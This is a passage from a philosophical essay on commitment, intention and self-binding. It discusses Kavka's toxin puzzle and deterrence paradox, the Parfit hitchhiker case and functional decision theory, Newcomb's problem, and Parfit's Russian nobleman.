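In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a case in which nobody else is relying on the person who has to act. A billionaire shows B a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do him no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay B a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, B intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether B has that intention. B doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and he is free to change his mind once he has it.

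B's first idea is to intend to drink the toxin, collect the money and then not drink it. But someone who plans not to drink doesn't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect this. B then decides that he will drink it, since a million dollars is well worth a day's illness. But he realises that by tomorrow afternoon, when he is due to drink it, the money will either be in his account or not, and drinking won't change that. He will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. Because he knows this now, he can't intend to drink.

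The billionaire's contract forbids B from creating incentives to drink the toxin. He can't hire a hitman to kill him if he doesn't drink, or sign an agreement to give everything he owns to the political party he likes least if he doesn't. The contract also forbids hypnosis. As midnight approaches, B grits his teeth and mutters that he will drink the toxin.

Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like. Their reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. He also concludes that a reason to intend something need not be a reason to do it. The million dollars gives B a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin, but B has no reason to actually drink it.

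Gauthier's reasoning about the harvest suggests that B should drink the toxin. Intending to drink it and then drinking it is the best course B can choose, because he can't choose to intend it and then not do it. This is harder to accept than Gauthier's view of the harvest, because B's help at least gets A's crops in, whereas nobody benefits if B drinks the toxin.

Now suppose that B finds it unthinkable to break a promise, even one to himself. An hour before midnight, he promises himself that he will drink the toxin. He fully expects to keep the promise, so he intends to drink, and the scanner detects this. By the next evening, he has received the money, drunk the toxin and become ill. Kavka mentions in passing that such a promise could help "one of those strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves.

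An unthinkable defection therefore gets B the money, but it avoids the puzzle without solving it. Kavka asks how someone can intend to do something that he will have no reason to do. A man who cannot consider breaking his promise isn't in that position, because having promised either gives him a reason to drink or leaves him with no other option. He must also have been like this before he met the billionaire, since he can't acquire such a barrier by midnight. Nor does winning the money make it rational to drink the toxin. By Parfit's standards, B has an irrational habit that happens to be worth a million dollars. (A conscience would work as well, if the guilt of breaking a promise to himself were worse than a day's illness.)

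### When being good gets in the way

A person who finds it unthinkable to break their word can make promises that other people can't. But *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) shows that finding an act unthinkable can stop a person from making a useful threat.

Suppose a country's leader believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent a nuclear attack. She can't bluff, because spies would find out. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, since it would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. Say the chance of an attack is 30% without a sincere threat and 1% with one, and that the attack and the retaliation would each kill 100 million people. A sincere threat then reduces the expected number of deaths from 30 million (30% of 100 million) to 2 million (1% of 200 million).

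It therefore seems right for her to intend to retaliate, although retaliating would be wrong. This conflicts with the common belief that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kavka replies that the intention has effects of its own. If it works, it prevents the situation in which she would have to act on it, and she may have no desire to retaliate at all.

But a rational and good person can't form the intention to retaliate, because she knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to do it. Trying harder would help her no more than it helps B with the toxin. A vengeful leader could form the intention easily, but Connie, who found it unthinkable to leave one bleeding child in the street, would be useless as a deterrent.

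Kavka concludes that a good person might have to try to corrupt herself. She can't become vengeful just by deciding to, but she could start a process that she expected to change her, as a lazy student might enrol at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. She would then risk becoming someone who would deliberately kill millions of people. If she were already vengeful, it might be wrong for her to reform.

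The philosopher Thomas Nagel called the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's moral integrity incoherent, because a person who was right to make the sacrifice would keep her integrity. Kavka answers that a person can do the right thing now and become worse as a result. He also considers how we would judge three leaders who could each prevent an attack by corrupting themselves. The first refuses and lets the attack happen, and she may seem too attached to her own purity. The second succeeds in corrupting herself, which makes us wonder how good she was to begin with. We tend to admire the third most, who sincerely tries to corrupt herself and fails.

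Such cases are probably rare. Kavka accepts that bluffing is usually a promising alternative, though he notes that a leader could bluff and try to corrupt herself at the same time. *Devils Bargains* adds that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical, since forming the intention might be wrong for an independent reason, such as being too risky.

Gauthier thinks that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent policy, it is also rational to retaliate when the policy fails, because we can't accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit replies that deterrence requires only the intention to retaliate. Nobody has to retaliate if deterrence works, and retaliating after it has failed can't make it succeed. Even when someone acts on a useful disposition, as B does by helping A, Parfit regards the act as an unwelcome side effect.

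### Sticking to the plan

Other philosophers have tried to explain why a plan might bind the person who made it. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen discusses people who can foresee that they will want to abandon a plan. A myopic person ignores the problem. A sophisticated person chooses only plans that he expects to carry out, or pays for a device to bind himself. A resolute person adopts the best plan and then carries it out because he adopted it.

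Suppose B could persuade A to help by paying 5 for an arrangement that forces B to return the help. A sophisticated B would get 12 − 5 = 7. A resolute B would not need the arrangement and would get 12. McClennen argues that resolute people do better by their own standards, and that this is a reason to regard them as rational.

The main objection is that when A's crops are ripe, B is choosing between 12 and 20, not between 12 and 7. On the usual view, a rational choice depends only on what can still happen, so a plan made a fortnight ago is not in itself a reason to act. Resolute people do better, which gives B a reason to become resolute, but Parfit would say that it gives him no reason to help A now. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele, 1996) criticises both McClennen's and Gauthier's responses to Kavka.

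Michael Bratman wanted an account that would support resisting temptation but not drinking the toxin. In "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention", he proposes asking how the person would later look back on what he did. The man who plans to wait for 100 tomorrow but is tempted by 60 today will regret it tomorrow if he takes the 60 and be glad if he waits, so he has a reason to stick to his plan. If B drinks the toxin, he will spend the evening wishing he hadn't, so he has no such reason.

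This matches what most people would say about the two cases, but it does little to protect A. Unless B has a conscience, he won't regret cheating A once he is in Florida. It is also unclear why regret tomorrow should decide what is rational today. If the man will be right to regret taking the 60, that must be because waiting was better, and that fact, rather than the regret, is his reason to wait. Regret is unreliable, too. The photography students came to like the print they couldn't swap, and a man who has taken the 60 may soon persuade himself that he needed it.

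In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton argues that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. A man who has resolved to run every morning may sincerely conclude, in a warm bed, that a rest would do him more good. He will stay in bed if he reconsiders his resolution, but Holton argues that it can be rational not to reconsider it. People form resolutions partly to withstand temptations that they expect, and a resolution can't do this if they reopen the question whenever they are tempted.

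The example of B's 1,000 promises supports Holton. When B concluded that he should break his word, he was usually wrong, so he had good reason not to trust such conclusions. The usual objection is that the man in bed may already believe that resting is better, in which case getting up means acting against his own judgement, which most philosophers consider irrational. Holton can answer that the man hasn't made a new judgement until he reconsiders. This is plausible for the man in bed, but less so for B. B can see without reconsidering anything that helping A will cost him 8 and bring him nothing, and temptation hasn't distorted his view.

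Holton's account is the closest of the three to the idea of an unthinkable act, because his runner doesn't weigh staying in bed against getting up. But the runner, unlike Connie, could seriously consider the alternative at any time.

### The hitchhiker's debt

Another of Parfit's cases is well known among decision theorists. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he won't pay. The driver can tell, and she leaves him in the desert for the night. He can't solve the problem by deciding to pay, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do.

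In later versions, the man will die if she leaves him, and the reward is $1,000. Suppose he values his life at $1,000,000 and the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. If he is someone who would pay, he can expect 0.99 × $999,000, or about $989,000, compared with 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000, if he isn't. Being someone who pays is better even if the driver's predictions are barely more accurate than a coin toss.

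These figures compare two kinds of people. By the time the man has to decide whether to pay, he is home, and nothing he does can undo the rescue. Under causal decision theory, people should judge an act by what it brings about, so he should keep the $1,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017 partly to deal with such cases. The driver made her prediction by working out how the man would reason when he got home. In their view, he should treat her prediction and his decision as results of the same reasoning, and ask which conclusion would work out best. He should therefore pay, because she will have rescued him if his reasoning leads to paying and left him in the desert if it leads to keeping the money.

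Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives the same answer in a slightly different way. The man chooses the policy that looks best before he knows whether the driver will rescue him, and he doesn't revise it when he learns that she has.

But these theories may describe good commitments rather than good choices. The philosopher Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* discusses a related puzzle. Someone can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that he would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that a person who could commit himself in advance to taking only the closed box should do so. But when the time came, this person would carry out his plan like an automaton rather than decide to take one box.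 Similarly, the hitchhiker in the desert may have good reason to make himself someone who pays, even if he has no good reason to pay once he is home.

The two readings differ if the driver rescued the man because she misjudged him, and he had never committed himself to anything. Under functional decision theory, he should still pay. On the other reading, he has no commitment to honour, so he has no reason to pay unless he feels that he owes her something.

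The philosopher William MacAskill gave a more extreme example in 2019. A man must take one of two boxes. He can see a bomb in one, and taking the other will cost him $100. A predictor who is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected him to pay the $100. Functional decision theory tells him to take the box with the bomb, because people who would take that box nearly always find it empty. Committing to this in advance might be a good bet, since it saves $100 at a tiny risk of death. But it is very hard to accept as advice to a man who is looking at the bomb, and this favours reading the theory as an account of commitments.

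Defenders can answer that people can't foresee every situation in which they would have wanted to be committed. A general policy of acting as they would have committed themselves to act covers cases they never thought of. But such a policy can leave people worse off. Schwarz imagines a demon who puts a million dollars in the closed box only for people who *would* take both boxes in the original puzzle. Everyone takes both boxes in this new game, but those committed to taking one in the original get only $1,000, while the others get $1,001,000.

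One of Schwarz's readers objects that such demons are rare, whereas people reward trustworthiness all the time. This seems right about daily life, and it gives B a good reason to be trustworthy among people like A. But that reason depends on how other people behave. Among bullies who exploit anyone who can't leave, B might do better with a different character.

Schwarz's automaton also differs from someone who finds it unthinkable not to pay. That person keeps his word because of what he cares about, and he still has to work out how to get the money to the driver. Like the butler who found that he couldn't lie to the constable, he might think about what to do and conclude that he must pay.

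### Should a younger man rule an older one?

The hitchhiker changes his mind within hours, but a commitment can last long enough for a person's values to change. Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks as "only his corrupted later self".

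In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise. Most people think that a person of sound mind can give such a release, even if the promise was to ignore it. Parfit compares this with a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. The husband's judgement about the land is also unclouded, unlike that of a smoker who asks for release during a craving.

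Even so, Parfit thinks the wife could reasonably believe she is still bound. She made her promise to the young man she loved, and she may feel that he no longer exists and that her middle-aged husband can't speak for him. On Parfit's view of personal identity, this is more than a figure of speech, because he thinks a person is connected to his earlier self mainly by memory, character and intentions, and that these connections can weaken over time.

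The argument also works against the young man. If the connections between him and his older self are weak, the older man has less reason to feel bound by what the younger one wanted. Parfit says that weaker connections may reduce a person's obligation to keep a promise. He also says that someone can promise to help another person's later selves, but that it is less clear he can bind his own later selves. The wife may therefore owe loyalty to the young man while her husband owes him very little. If she has changed as much as her husband has, her promise may have weakened too.

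Someone could abuse this way of speaking by saying that only his past self robbed a bank this morning. Parfit replies that other people can usually tell when such a claim is insincere. That answers the robber's claim, but honest people could still disagree about how much a man must change before his wife should treat him as somebody else.

The nobleman's case is harder than that of the man tempted by 60 today, who will soon wish he had kept to his plan. The nobleman never returns to his old opinion. If he loses the land, he may regret it for the rest of his life, so Bratman's test favours his older self. His younger self's decision isn't wiser just because it came first. The young nobleman had never run an estate and may have been naive, or his older self may have grown greedy, as he feared.

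Jon Elster came to have such doubts about self-binding. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he presented it as a way for imperfectly rational people to get what they rationally want. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he was more sceptical about extending the idea to politics. The people who write a constitution are often binding somebody else, such as their opponents or later generations, rather than themselves. They also tend to write it during a crisis, when they may be less calm than the people it will bind. An individual can make the same mistake by swearing revenge in a rage so that he can't relent when he calms down.

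If Parfit is right about changes of character, a young man who binds his older self is much like these politicians. He is making rules for someone with different values, who has no say in them. His wife could take this as a reason to listen to her husband before she refuses him, even if she still thinks she owes the young man her loyalty. If she finds it unthinkable to break her promise, she can't seriously consider what her husband tells her, and a decision the young man made before he owned the land will settle the matter.
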